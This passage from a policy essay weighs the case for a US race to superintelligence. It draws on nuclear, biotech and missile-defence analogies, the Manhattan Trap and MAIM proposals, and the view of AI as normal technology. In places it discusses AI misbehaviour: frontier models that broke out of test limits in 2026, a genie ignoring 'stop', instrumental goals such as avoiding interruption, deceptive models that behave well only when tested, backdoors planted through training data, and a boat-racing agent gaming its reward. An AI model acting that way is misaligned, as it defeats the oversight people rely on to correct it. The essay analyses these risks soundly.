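Kent (2003) points out in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that the 1946 report gives no probability and nothing from which to derive one. In 2000 Bethe told Kent, through an intermediary, that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head". Kent infers that Compton did give Buck the number, because Compton does not seem to have corrected Buck in the three years before he died. Nautilus is more doubtful, because many of Buck's quotations repeat Compton's memoir almost word for word. So there is decent evidence that Compton would not have accepted a large risk, weak evidence that he set a numerical limit, and no evidence of a calculation he could have compared with that limit.

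If Compton did mean it, the limit was loose. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone means about 7,000 expected deaths, not counting later generations. Kent argues that matching ordinary policy on radiation hazards would require keeping the risk of a global catastrophe below about one in a quadrillion per year. Compton accepted other risks without any figure. In 1942 he let Fermi build the first nuclear reactor under the stands of a Chicago football field, though he knew that a runaway reaction in the city would be a disaster, according to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016).

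People now use the episode as an analogy for AI. Alex Zhao, an OpenAI researcher, did so in a comment on the July 2026 petition for a way to slow AI development. He said that the Manhattan Project had thought it might ignite the atmosphere and ran the test anyway, and he feared that competition with China would push AI developers into similar risks. His fear may be right, but the analogy is weak because, by most accounts, the physicists had answered the question before the test. They could do so because ignition depended on whether one rate exceeded another, and they could assume a pessimistic value for anything they had not measured. Nobody has found a comparable condition for loss of control of an AI system.

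### International control of atomic energy, 1946

After the war, American officials knew that other countries could eventually build a bomb, but not how soon. Groves said it could take up to twenty years, while many scientists expected four or five. According to CERN Courier, many of the project's scientists did not want the United States and Britain to have the political advantage of being the only countries with the bomb, but Winston Churchill and James Byrnes, Truman's secretary of state, did.

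In March 1946 a group under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make fuel for bombs. The group reasoned that inspectors alone would not be enough, because a country could run a plant for electricity and divert the fuel. If an international body ran the plants, any government that seized one would reveal its intent to build bombs, and the others would have perhaps a year to respond. Lilienthal had led the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public corporation that built dams and sold electricity in the American South. The proposed authority closely resembled it, as Jervis would expect of a plan from someone reasoning from his own career.

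Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the United Nations in June, used a different precedent, the Nuremberg trials of Nazi leaders, which were then under way. He cited them as a model for punishing individuals who broke the rules, and he insisted that no country should be able to veto the penalties. The United States would keep its bombs until the system was working. The Soviet Union proposed that countries ban and destroy the weapons first. At the end of the year the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, which in practice meant the plan had failed. *Atomic Shield*, the official history by Hewlett and Duncan, follows the discussions into 1947. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

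Americans expected their nuclear monopoly to last more than a decade longer than it did, which made it easier for them to insist on their own terms. A more flexible plan might still have failed, since Stalin already had a large program and stolen American designs. For AI, the most useful part of this history may be Acheson and Lilienthal's question of how much warning other countries would get if one broke the rules. Uranium mines and enrichment plants are large and fixed. Data centers are large too, but someone can copy a finished model in minutes.

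### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and put it into bacteria. They had no record of harm from this and no way to estimate how likely harm was. Some worried that a common gut bacterium might pick up genes from a tumor virus and spread them. In July 1974 a committee led by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments until they understood the hazards better.

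In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, California, to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA experiments, which they compared to work with dangerous germs. Laboratories already used stricter precautions for more dangerous germs, so the participants sorted the experiments by estimated risk and matched each group to a level of containment. They also proposed a new safeguard, bacterial strains weakened so that they could not survive outside the laboratory. Most of the experiments that scientists had postponed could then go ahead under these conditions, while the riskiest stayed off limits. The National Institutes of Health, which funds much American medical research, issued binding rules for its grant holders in June 1976 and began to loosen them within a few years, as evidence accumulated that the standard laboratory strains could not easily become dangerous.

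No known epidemic has come from recombinant DNA research. The precautions may have prevented harm, or there may have been little harm to prevent. James Watson, who signed the 1974 letter calling for a pause, later took the second view and regretted signing. But the general pause lasted about seven months, and officials could relax the rules as they learned more, so even if Watson was right, little was lost.

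The 1974 pause on some recombinant DNA experiments held partly because the people who could break it were few and depended on the same public funds. Berg wrote in 2008 that the scientists of 1974 mostly worked for public institutions and could speak freely, whereas many now work for companies with commercial interests. Many AI researchers also work for companies, and a public funder's rules would not reach companies that build frontier models with private money.

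### The Strategic Defense Initiative, 1983

On March 23, 1983, President Reagan asked the American scientific community that had built nuclear weapons to find a way to make them "impotent and obsolete". The Strategic Defense Initiative that followed aimed to shoot down Soviet missiles, partly with lasers and other weapons in space. Supporters compared it to the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon landings, in which the government had achieved goals that seemed out of reach.

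Reagan's advisers did not know whether a defense against nuclear missiles was possible, and most of the government's experts had not studied the idea before he announced it. Teller, who forty years earlier had asked whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere, was among those promoting the new weapons. Critics pointed out that the moon landing had not faced an opponent. The Soviet Union could add decoys and more warheads, probably for less than the defense would cost. In 1987 a panel of the American Physical Society concluded that it would take a decade or more of intensive research just to learn whether laser and particle-beam weapons could provide such a defense.

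The program spent roughly $30 billion in its first ten years and never produced the shield. Its defenders say that it frightened Soviet leaders and helped to end the Cold War, though historians disagree about how much it contributed. Reagan's refusal to confine its testing to the laboratory also blocked a sweeping arms agreement at Reykjavik in 1986. In Khong's terms, the analogy set the stakes well but was a poor predictor of success.

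### Testing the Manhattan Project comparison for AI

Officials and their advisers now often compare AI to the Manhattan Project, and in 2024 a commission of the US Congress called for a program modeled on it to reach AGI. Neustadt and May's advice to list differences as well as similarities is a good way to check the comparison.

The Manhattan Project had a known physical goal. Scientists discovered in 1938 that uranium nuclei can split, and soon saw that a large enough mass might sustain a chain reaction. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* recounts that while Los Alamos was still under construction, Oppenheimer wrote down the questions his laboratory had to answer, including what was known about critical masses and what affected a bomb's efficiency. These questions had numerical answers. A single test in the desert could show whether the bomb worked, but there is no agreed test for AGI.

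The US government was the only customer for the first atomic bombs. It paid about $2 billion, set the specification and decided when to use the bombs. AI companies sell to businesses, governments and the public, and raise most of their money from investors. A government agency can pay for special features, but the companies would keep building general-purpose systems without its business.

The atomic bomb was at first a single weapon, though William Laurence, a reporter allowed into the Manhattan Project's laboratories, recalls in *The Hell Bomb* that Los Alamos scientists were considering hydrogen bomb designs by the spring of 1945. Officials could regulate bombs separately from most of the economy. By contrast, an AI model that finds software flaws can help people fix or exploit them, and may also draft letters. Rules such as keeping nuclear launch decisions in human hands therefore restrict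 one use of AI without restricting the technology itself.

Secrecy only partly worked during the war. The Manhattan Project did not tell most of its 130,000 workers what they were working on, but Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the bomb's design to the Soviet Union. Robert Bacher, a physicist who had helped to build the bomb, complained in 1950 that secrecy kept citizens from judging atomic policy. AI companies can hide the weights of their best models, but they publish some research, hire from one another and sell access to their products. A government that wanted wartime secrecy would have to stop much of this.

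DuPont built and ran the Manhattan Project's plutonium plants under an Army contract for a fee of one dollar, and the government owned the plants. Today AI companies own the models and data centers and employ the researchers. To run a similar project for AI, the government would have to buy the companies' cooperation or compel it.

Defenders of the comparison reasonably reply that the bomb's goal looks clearer in hindsight than it did at the time. In 1942 nobody knew which method would produce enough fuel, so the Army paid for several ways of enriching uranium and for reactors that made plutonium. In 1944 the laboratory found that its simplest bomb design would not work with plutonium and switched to a harder one. This looks like good practice under deep uncertainty, and a government could copy it for AI by funding several approaches to the same problem, including safety.

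Supporters of the comparison with the atomic bomb can also point to physical bottlenecks. The need for uranium and huge plants limited who could build a bomb, much as the need for advanced chips limits who can build a frontier model. Guarding a model against foreign spies may also be easier in a government facility than in a company that has to release products. These points support public spending, security and control of supplies, but they do not show that the first country to build AGI will be able to control what it does, a problem the bomb did not pose.

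The weakest part of the comparison with the Manhattan Project is the race against a rival. The project began largely out of fear that Germany would build the bomb first, but according to Inside Science, Germany had mostly given up trying by 1942, chiefly for practical reasons. The Allies learned this only late in the war, and they continued the project after Germany surrendered. An official who cites the project as a reason to race China therefore needs separate evidence of what China is building and how quickly.

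## The belief that a superintelligence will do whatever its owner asks

Officials who hold the wish-granter conception believe a superintelligence will do whatever its owner asks, so they want their own country to own it first. They reason as people did about the atomic bomb in 1945, when everyone knew roughly what the bomb did and what mattered was who had it. But a superintelligence might misunderstand an order, which a bomb cannot do. The comparison of intelligent machines to wish-granting spirits goes back to the early days of computing, when a mathematician used it as a warning.

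### Wiener's fables and Bostrom's genie

Norbert Wiener taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) disputed the popular belief that machines can produce only what people have put into them, and that people can therefore always intervene. His counterexample was a checkers program that could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. He added that machines work so fast that people may not understand a mistake until long after it has done damage.

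Wiener illustrated the danger with stories in which magic carries out requests literally. The sorcerer's apprentice enchants a broom to carry water and nearly drowns because he does not know how to stop it. In "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation after machinery kills his son. Wiener also described a bottle factory programmed for maximum output that bankrupts its owner by making bottles nobody will buy, and a machine that learns nuclear strategy from war games and wins on points at the cost of the nation's survival. He wrote that people who cannot interfere with a machine once it has started had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He returned to the idea in a 1964 passage, reprinted by The Marginalian (2019), in which he worried about handing decisions to "an inexorable magic or an inexorable machine".

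Wiener worried not only that a machine would faithfully carry out a bad order, but also that it might stop following orders, which better-worded wishes would not prevent. Slaveholders wanted slaves who were both clever and obedient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He thought that many Greek philosophers must have dominated the less intelligent Romans who owned them.

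In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the fables into a classification of AI systems. An oracle answers questions, and a genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign pursues broad, long-term goals without waiting for commands, and a tool is software with no will of its own, like a spreadsheet. People who think of superintelligence as a wish-granter are betting that the first one will be a good genie.

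Bostrom thought genies were less safe than they appear. An owner would want a genie that understands what people mean, as an excellent butler does. But a genie that good could guess most orders in advance, which would make it almost a sovereign. The owner could still say "stop", but the genie would ignore this if carrying out the previous order had become its final goal. The owner might also ask for a preview of the consequences before confirming an order. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, points out that the genie would have to summarize an enormous future in a short conversation. If it misunderstood its owner's values, it would not know which details to mention.

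Bostrom worried about even a perfectly obedient superintelligence, because a genie or an oracle would give enormous power to whoever controlled it. Other people's safety would depend on what that person wanted.

### What officials, advisers and companies have said

American officials have talked more about winning than about whether AI will obey its owner. President Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" is typical. In the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, he called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", and his advisers promised new drugs, new materials and an industrial revolution. They also wrote that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. Someone who thinks of AI as an extremely useful tool could say all of this, so it doesn't show that officials expect a superintelligence to do whatever its owner asks.

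Advisers to the government have come closer to the wish-granter conception. In November 2024 all 12 members of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on China, approved its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). Their first recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. They defined AGI as AI at least as good as people in every cognitive domain, and added that it would surpass "the sharpest human minds at every task", which is close to superintelligence. They proposed multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data center companies, and the Pentagon's highest priority rating for the supplies those companies need. Neither measure addresses how anyone would control the AI.

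Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, discussed the plan with Axios (2025). When the reporter asked whether he thought the fear of humans losing control was real, Kuiken answered, "I would rather have the United States government with this capability", and said he would take American democracy over the Chinese government any day. He then acknowledged that there were "definitely risks along the way". Axios condensed the interview, so he may have said more, but the printed answer is mostly about who should own AGI.

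Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who run the consultancy Gladstone AI, spent a year studying how a national superintelligence project might work and interviewed more than 100 specialists. In *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), they predict that superintelligence will give a "decisive, and possibly permanent strategic advantage to whoever builds and controls it first", and warn in the same sentence that it may not be easy to control.

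People who build AI, or used to, have made some of the strongest claims about the power superintelligence would give whoever has it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that those who have it "will wield complete dominance over those who don't" (quoted in Katzke and Futerman 2024, *The Manhattan Trap*). Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. They compare a country that alone has superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. But they do not expect superintelligence to obey. They write that losing control is "highly likely and the default" if people let AI systems improve themselves at full speed with existing safeguards.

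### The four premises

The case for racing to own a superintelligence depends on four premises: it will arrive soon, it will be decisive, it will obey its owner, and its first owner will be able to keep the lead. An official who thinks each premise is 80 percent likely, and independent of the others, should put the chance that all four are true at about 41 percent.

The best argument for early arrival is that AI is taking over AI research. In February 2025 people inside frontier laboratories told Harris and Harris that AI had written as much as half of their code, and that they expected 75 percent by the end of the year. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a possible next step, in which 10,000 copies of a system do excellent research at 100 times human speed. Even if progress were only ten times faster overall, a decade of AI development would take a year. Amodei expects "a country of geniuses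 in a data center" within a few years, according to the introduction to the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*.

The weak point of this premise is extrapolation. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a Washington think tank, warned that leaders did not appreciate how much of the urgency came from assuming that a recent trend in data and computing power would continue. The trend has continued, and this year's mathematical proofs make the warning less persuasive. But it is easier to train AI to write proofs and programs, because a computer can check or run them. Nobody can check a plan for winning a war or governing a country that way, so skill at those tasks may come later.

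The best argument that superintelligence would be decisive is that it would speed up all military research, so its owner could have many new weapons at once. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of advantage. A cyberweapon that destroyed a rival's power grid would give its owner great influence, but the rival could still use its nuclear weapons. AI that could find every submarine and mobile missile launcher, or build a working missile defense, could remove the threat of nuclear retaliation and leave one state in charge.

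However, only the second level is decisive in the way the argument for a race requires, and it is very hard to reach. Katzke and Futerman point out that the leap in military power would have to be sudden, because rivals could match a gradual one or interfere with it. It would also have to stop a nuclear rival from credibly threatening to strike back. They note that the United States might win an all-out war with China but is not willing to lose a major city doing so, which means a defense that lets a few missiles through is not enough.

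The best evidence that a superintelligence would obey its owner is that today's models seldom take requests too literally. They learned from a vast amount of human writing and can usually work out what someone means by a vague request, which is much of what Bostrom wanted from his butler. Companies have a commercial reason to keep improving this ability. Harris and Harris are hopeful that researchers can make control reliable enough for a national project.

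But a system can understand an order without being inclined to follow it. The frontier models that broke out of the limits of their tests in the summer of 2026 were among the best ever made at understanding instructions. Harris and Harris also report that researchers typically put the chance of losing control of superintelligence between 10 and 80 percent. This range is based on conversations with 12 current or former employees of frontier laboratories, so it is weak evidence of the average opinion in the field, but it does show that people close to the work disagree widely. Those with a financial interest in the laboratories gave similar answers to those without one, which is evidence against the suspicion that they were exaggerating the danger for profit.

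Even an obedient system may obey someone other than its owner. A former Israeli cyber operative told Harris and Harris that the worst outcome would be an American "AI superweapon" with a backdoor that China or Russia had planted through its training data. The weapon would seem to work perfectly until the rival used the backdoor.

The last premise is that the first owner can keep the lead. The argument for it is that a small lead can grow if AI improves AI, and the leader can use its systems to disrupt everyone else's. Harris and Harris want a national project to disrupt others' systems from the start. Hendrycks and colleagues think a first mover's advantage might last for years, or indefinitely.

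Theft is the main problem for this premise. Harris and Harris believe that China has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American laboratories, and they write that until someone secures them "there is no lead for us to lose". In the scenario they describe, an American laboratory gets close to superintelligence, China notices and steals what it needs, and Chinese agents quietly sabotage the laboratory while Chinese companies finish the work. The Soviet Union still had to build reactors and factories after it stole bomb designs, but a country that steals a model needs only enough chips to run it.

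### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman accept the assumptions behind a race and ask what else follows from them. The first assumption is that superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage to the first state that builds it. The second is that states are rational, know what superintelligence can do, and care most about their own survival.

The first consequence is a risk of war. If the United States sees that superintelligence would be decisive, China sees it too, and an American project then threatens China's survival. China might attack data centers or chip factories before the project is finished, perhaps using cyberattacks or conventional weapons to try to keep the war small. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways a race might avoid this danger. China might not realize what is at stake, but then the United States has no Chinese project to race against. The Americans might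 keep their project secret, but its huge data centers and electricity use would be hard to hide. Or China might hold off because it thinks it can win, but then the race is close and the leader has no time to spare for safety. Spying makes the leader's position worse, because China either steals the technology and keeps up or fails and has more reason to attack.

The risk of losing control is higher for a project that gets this far. Losing control is worse if the system can overpower every army. It is also more likely, because a decisive advantage requires abilities to improve so fast that nobody can catch up, which leaves little time to develop and test new safety methods. Faster AI progress therefore strengthens the case that superintelligence is decisive but weakens the case that it obeys.

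If the project succeeds and the system obeys, a few people would control it, and they would have a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country as well as over China. An American project meant to protect democracy from Chinese dictatorship could make a coup in Washington much easier.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same. They give illustrative payoffs, shown here for one state.

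| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

Holding back is better by 10 to 2 if the rival also holds back, but racing is better by 1 to 0 if the rival races. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11 percent chance that its rival will too. Imperfect inspections could give it that much confidence.

Almost everything depends on the 2, the payoff for racing alone, which is low because of the dangers of war, loss of control and dictatorship. Officials who are sure that superintelligence will obey, and that nobody will attack in time, would put this payoff well above 10. They would then race whatever the rival did. If both sides thought this way, they would be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which both race although both would be better off holding back. The argument is therefore most persuasive to officials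 who, like Hendrycks and colleagues, believe that superintelligence will be decisive and doubt that it will obey.

A treaty to hold back from building superintelligence also needs a way to check compliance. Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from ordinary AI because it would need the very largest data centers, and that inspectors could check for one without learning much else. This is the least convincing part of the paper, because the companies closest to superintelligence train commercial products in those same data centers, so an inspector would have to judge what a model will become. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that inspections would be harder if developers could spread training over many sites or learned to train with much less computing power.

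### The replies

Supporters of a race often reply that a rival will build superintelligence anyway. In Katzke and Futerman's terms, this means the chance of the rival holding back is below 11 percent. They also give an example in which racing makes sense without a treaty. Suppose American officials see a 10 percent chance of losing control of their own system, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If they consider Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, they will go ahead. An agreement would have to get the chance of a Chinese system below 10 percent to change their minds.

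The commission that recommended the race did little to answer the factual question of how likely China is to build superintelligence regardless of what the United States does. Critics noted at the time that its report of nearly 800 pages gave no evidence that China was racing to AGI.

Hendrycks and colleagues agree that rivals will not hold back voluntarily. They think a moratorium would fail because armies want the abilities it would forbid and nobody could verify it. But they reject a Manhattan Project, since satellites would easily spot the site and China would not wait for the United States to finish. They propose deterrence by sabotage, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Each power would warn the others that it will disable any project aimed at dominance. A power would start with spying and hidden interference, such as corrupting a model's training, then move on to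 open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, and use missiles only as a last resort. They argue that this is close to the situation today, because data centers above ground cannot survive hypersonic missiles and underground ones take three to five times as long to build. They would combine deterrence with keeping advanced chips away from terrorists and strengthening the domestic economy.

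MAIM would restrain a confident racer more reliably than a promise would, because it does not depend on the racer doubting its project. But for it to work, both sides must agree on which projects are bids for dominance. A government that cannot tell a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial one may sabotage the wrong data center or wait too long. The target may also mistake sabotage for the start of a wider war. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that inspections would reduce these risks, so their plan eventually needs much the same verification as the treaty they consider toothless.

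Others reply that a careful leader is safer than a careless one. A country two years ahead can spend one of those years on safety, but a country two weeks ahead cannot. This is a strong argument for having a lead but a weaker one for racing, because the leader has to be willing to use up the lead. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in a race would accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind.

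The reply also depends on what the rival would do otherwise. Suppose a careful country would have a 10 percent chance of losing control of its system and a careless one would have a 40 percent chance. Considering only the risk of losing control, the careful country makes the world safer by building first only if the careless one has more than a 25 percent chance of otherwise building its own. The careful country must also be able to stop the careless one from building afterward, or the world faces both risks.

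### Diminishing returns to intelligence

Most of these arguments, including the Manhattan Trap, assume that enough intelligence can quickly produce almost anything. Amodei disputes this in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He wants people to think about the "marginal returns to intelligence", in the way economists think about the returns to labor. On a small field, the tenth farmhand adds less to the harvest than the second, because the amount of land now limits the harvest. Similarly, extra intelligence helps less once a project is waiting for something else, like an experiment, a factory or a regulator's permission. Amodei thinks people should ask "how much does being smarter help with this task, and on what timescale?", and the economist Jones opens a paper on AI with that question.

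Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, with six years of thinking and four years of trials that nobody can speed up. A superintelligence that did all the thinking instantly would still need four years. That would be wonderful for patients, but the superintelligence could not produce the drug as soon as its owner asked for it.

Amodei has made the same point about how smart AI needs to be. In an interview with the journalist Ross Douthat, quoted in the forum post *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence*, he said, "You don't have to have the full Machine God", and doubted that it would be much more effective than 100 million geniuses. He still expects AI to be extremely capable. *The Adolescence of Technology* repeats his definition of "powerful AI" as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. He also doesn't think that limits on intelligence rule out a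 large military advantage. Katzke and Futerman count him among those who want democracies to lead, because he has called for democracies to use AI to reach "robust military superiority".

If he is right, this weakens the premise of decisiveness most. A plan for tracking every submarine is useless until someone has built the sensors and put them in the ocean. Rivals can see that work and could use the time it takes to copy the system or find a defense. The returns probably diminish more slowly for software, where experiments are quick. A cyberattack needs no factory, and AI research needs mainly chips and electricity, so AI could still improve very fast while its effects on the physical world lagged behind.

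Amodei's argument does not make obedience more likely, since a system can be limited by slow experiments and still pursue the wrong goal. But if he is right, people would have more time to notice and correct the problem. Rivals would also have less reason to attack early, which weakens both the Manhattan Trap and the case for the race. Countries would compete over many years, and the winner might be the one that was best at building things and putting AI to use, even if another country had trained the first superintelligence.

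## Superintelligence as a tool and as an actor with aims of its own

If experiments, factories and regulators limit what a superintelligence can do, officials could treat it much like other powerful technologies. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make that case in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the best-known defense of the view that AI is a tool. They think people can and should keep AI under control, and they consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent. "Normal" does not mean minor here, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too.

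### Slow adoption

A new AI ability has little effect on the economy until somebody builds a product around it, people learn to use the product, and organizations change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor think the last step takes decades. Electricity took that long to pay off in factories because owners gained little from replacing their steam engines until they also redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

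In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that trying a product is different from relying on it. They are responding to the common argument that ChatGPT's early growth is evidence that software spreads faster. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1 percent of its users chose one on any given day.

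AI adoption is slowest where mistakes can do serious harm. The hospital software company Epic made a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it could predict sepsis in patients whose doctors already suspected it.

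### Control as ordinary engineering

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's abilities may grow indefinitely. They distinguish ability from power, meaning the capacity to change the world, and argue that people can withhold power from even a very capable system. Engineers already know many ways to do this, such as giving a program access only to the files it needs, making its actions reversible, and installing circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a threshold. Narayanan and Kapoor don't recommend having a person approve every action, because the reviewer tends to start approving actions without checking them, or the company loses business to a less careful competitor.

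Catastrophic misalignment occurs when an advanced AI causes a disaster by acting against its makers' intent. "AI as Normal Technology" calls this a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the matter. The paper gives the example of a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If the robot broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owner would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with something important. A system that behaves well until it has power is a harder case. The paper treats such deception as an engineering problem too, since developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to help detect it.

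### Resilience instead of restriction

A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether a marketer or a thief will send it. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defenses against misuse belong outside the model, for example in email filters and browsers. They want governments to invest in resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage when something goes wrong. They oppose nonproliferation, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI through licenses, export controls or bans on publishing weights. They argue that the knowledge needed to build it is already widespread, and that if everyone depended on a few companies, a flaw in one model would affect all its customers.

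The journalist Derek Thompson accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the economy but not their view of safety. He argues that AI developers do not know in advance what dangerous abilities a new model will have, so governments may need to block some releases. Their *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) replies that models with published weights trail the best ones by only months, so restrictions can delay access to such abilities only by months.

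Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that slow adoption of AI offers no protection against misuse, because attackers do not have to wait for organizations to adopt it. They admit that the US government is bad at the quick defensive work this requires. Resilience, the policy that follows from treating AI as a tool, is hard for the government to carry out because it needs money from Congress, cooperation among agencies, and better security at thousands of schools and hospitals. Restricting a few companies is easier, since a president can do it with one order.

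Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay leaves out military AI, which they say needs separate analysis because it involves secret capabilities and different pressures. A defense official who cites the essay to show that adoption will be slow is applying its argument to a case they excluded.

### How the predictions fared in 2026

The economic prediction has done best. By May 2026 Thompson could cite average US growth, unemployment below 5 percent, and rising employment and wages even in jobs that had looked vulnerable to automation. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because someone who expects a sudden upheaval in 2030 would also expect ordinary statistics in 2026.

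Better evidence comes from Narayanan's July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, which reported his team's tests of agents built on models from three leading companies. Over about two years, accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. If an agent always succeeds on the same 70 percent of an agency's tasks, the agency can hand those tasks over, but if the agent fails unpredictably on any task three times in ten, somebody has to check everything. None of the agent benchmarks the team examined distinguishes these two cases.

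Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, because they think good forecasters are already close to the limit that chance imposes. In a comparison run by Metaculus, professional forecasters led the best bots by 20 points in spring 2025, but by summer 2026 the lead was 0.26 points, a statistical tie. That is roughly where they expect machines to level off, so the prediction has held so far, but it will be wrong if the bots pull clearly ahead.

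Their doubts about AI research have fared worse. In the keynote, Narayanan said that language models seemed "nowhere close" to the "Eureka moments" of human science, apart from a few possible exceptions in narrow fields. That summer, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) seemed to support him. The study gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars of computing power, and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. In September, however, OpenAI's model produced its proof for the Navier–Stokes problem. This fits Narayanan's expectation that AI would do best at checkable work, but "nowhere close" was too strong.

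Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. Even then, they expect outside limits such as clinical trials to hold.

### "Human-defined objectives" in American law

US officials treat AI as a kind of tool whenever they apply its statutory definition, which Congress enacted in January 2021. Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)* gives the text, which covers a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". President Trump's January 2025 order on American AI leadership adopted the same definition. The wording suits a spam filter or a film recommender, and Congress was probably not taking a position on superintelligence.

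Knowing a system's objective is not enough to predict what it will do. Narayanan and Kapoor mention an AI agent that learned to play a boat-racing game. Its makers rewarded it for points, and it learned to circle one area hitting the same targets instead of finishing the race. The agent met the objective humans had defined but did not do what they wanted.

The gap is wider for a general-purpose agent. The developer trains it on text and feedback, a user gives it a task, and the agent chooses the steps. An official who has to record the system's objective might write "find software flaws". A supervisor could not tell from that entry whether the agent would break into another network to find them. The definition also does not specify whose objectives count. A developer, an agency and a criminal who hides instructions in a document are all human, and an agent may receive conflicting objectives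 from all three.

A system pursuing a goal nobody gave it would probably still count as AI under the statute, which requires only that a system *can* work toward human-defined objectives, as a runaway system still could. A lawyer might argue otherwise, but the bigger risk is that agencies will ask what a system is for and not what else it might do. The OECD's 2019 definition used nearly the same phrase about human-defined objectives, but in 2023 the OECD replaced it with "explicit or implicit objectives", which leaves room for goals that nobody wrote down.

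### Altman's tool

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate committee on May 8, 2025 that AGI would be "the most powerful tool ever created". In his written statement, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (Altman, 2025), he also predicted an age when everyone's life could be better than anyone's is today. He said the future could be "almost unimaginably bright", but only if an American-led version of AI prevailed over an authoritarian one.

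Narayanan and Kapoor's conception of AI as a tool holds that people stay in control and that the effects arrive slowly. Altman's version kept human control but not the slow pace, since he was confident that AGI would arrive during Trump's term and expected major advances within three years. A tool that soon makes everyone better off than anyone is now, provided the right country has it, is close to a wish-granter. It belongs in the decision table's column for obedient and decisive AI, where racing is the best option by a wide margin. A senator who heard only the word "tool" might have placed it in the next column, where racing is only slightly better than deploying in stages.

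Altman told the senators that AGI had to be safe and would create new risks. But he was also there to promote data centers, and he asked for less oversight than he once had. Fortune (2025) noted that in earlier testimony he had proposed a federal agency to license and audit powerful models. This time, when Senator Maria Cantwell asked whether the industry needed federal support for technical standards, the three other executives said yes. Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful," according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025).

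### The case for an actor

In the view of superintelligence as an actor, a system can have aims of its own without being conscious or hostile, because the behavior it learns can differ from the objective people define. Developers train a model until it performs well, but they cannot tell from the result what its aims are. If they let it work for days with access to real computers, it has to choose many intermediate goals. Some of these, such as getting more access or avoiding interruption, are useful for almost any task.

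A system that can tell when people are testing it may behave well in the test and differently afterward. This is the best answer to the paperclip robot example. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on a system earning trust in small matters before anyone gives it large ones, but a deceptive system would earn trust in the same way. They reply that developers can look inside the model, but this works only as well as the methods for doing so. The view of superintelligence as an actor does not depend on fast adoption either. *AI is not normal technology* (2026) accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but says it does not follow that AI is like earlier technologies.

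The break-ins by frontier models in the summer of 2026 make it harder to call the risk speculative, at least for smaller losses of control, but they do not establish that the models had aims of their own. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues ask what the test instructions said, because a badly worded instruction can produce behavior that looks like a model pursuing its own goal. A model told to win a hacking exercise by any means might leave the exercise because it took the instruction too literally, as in Wiener's fables. Better instructions could prevent that, but they would not stop a model that understood the limits and ignored them.

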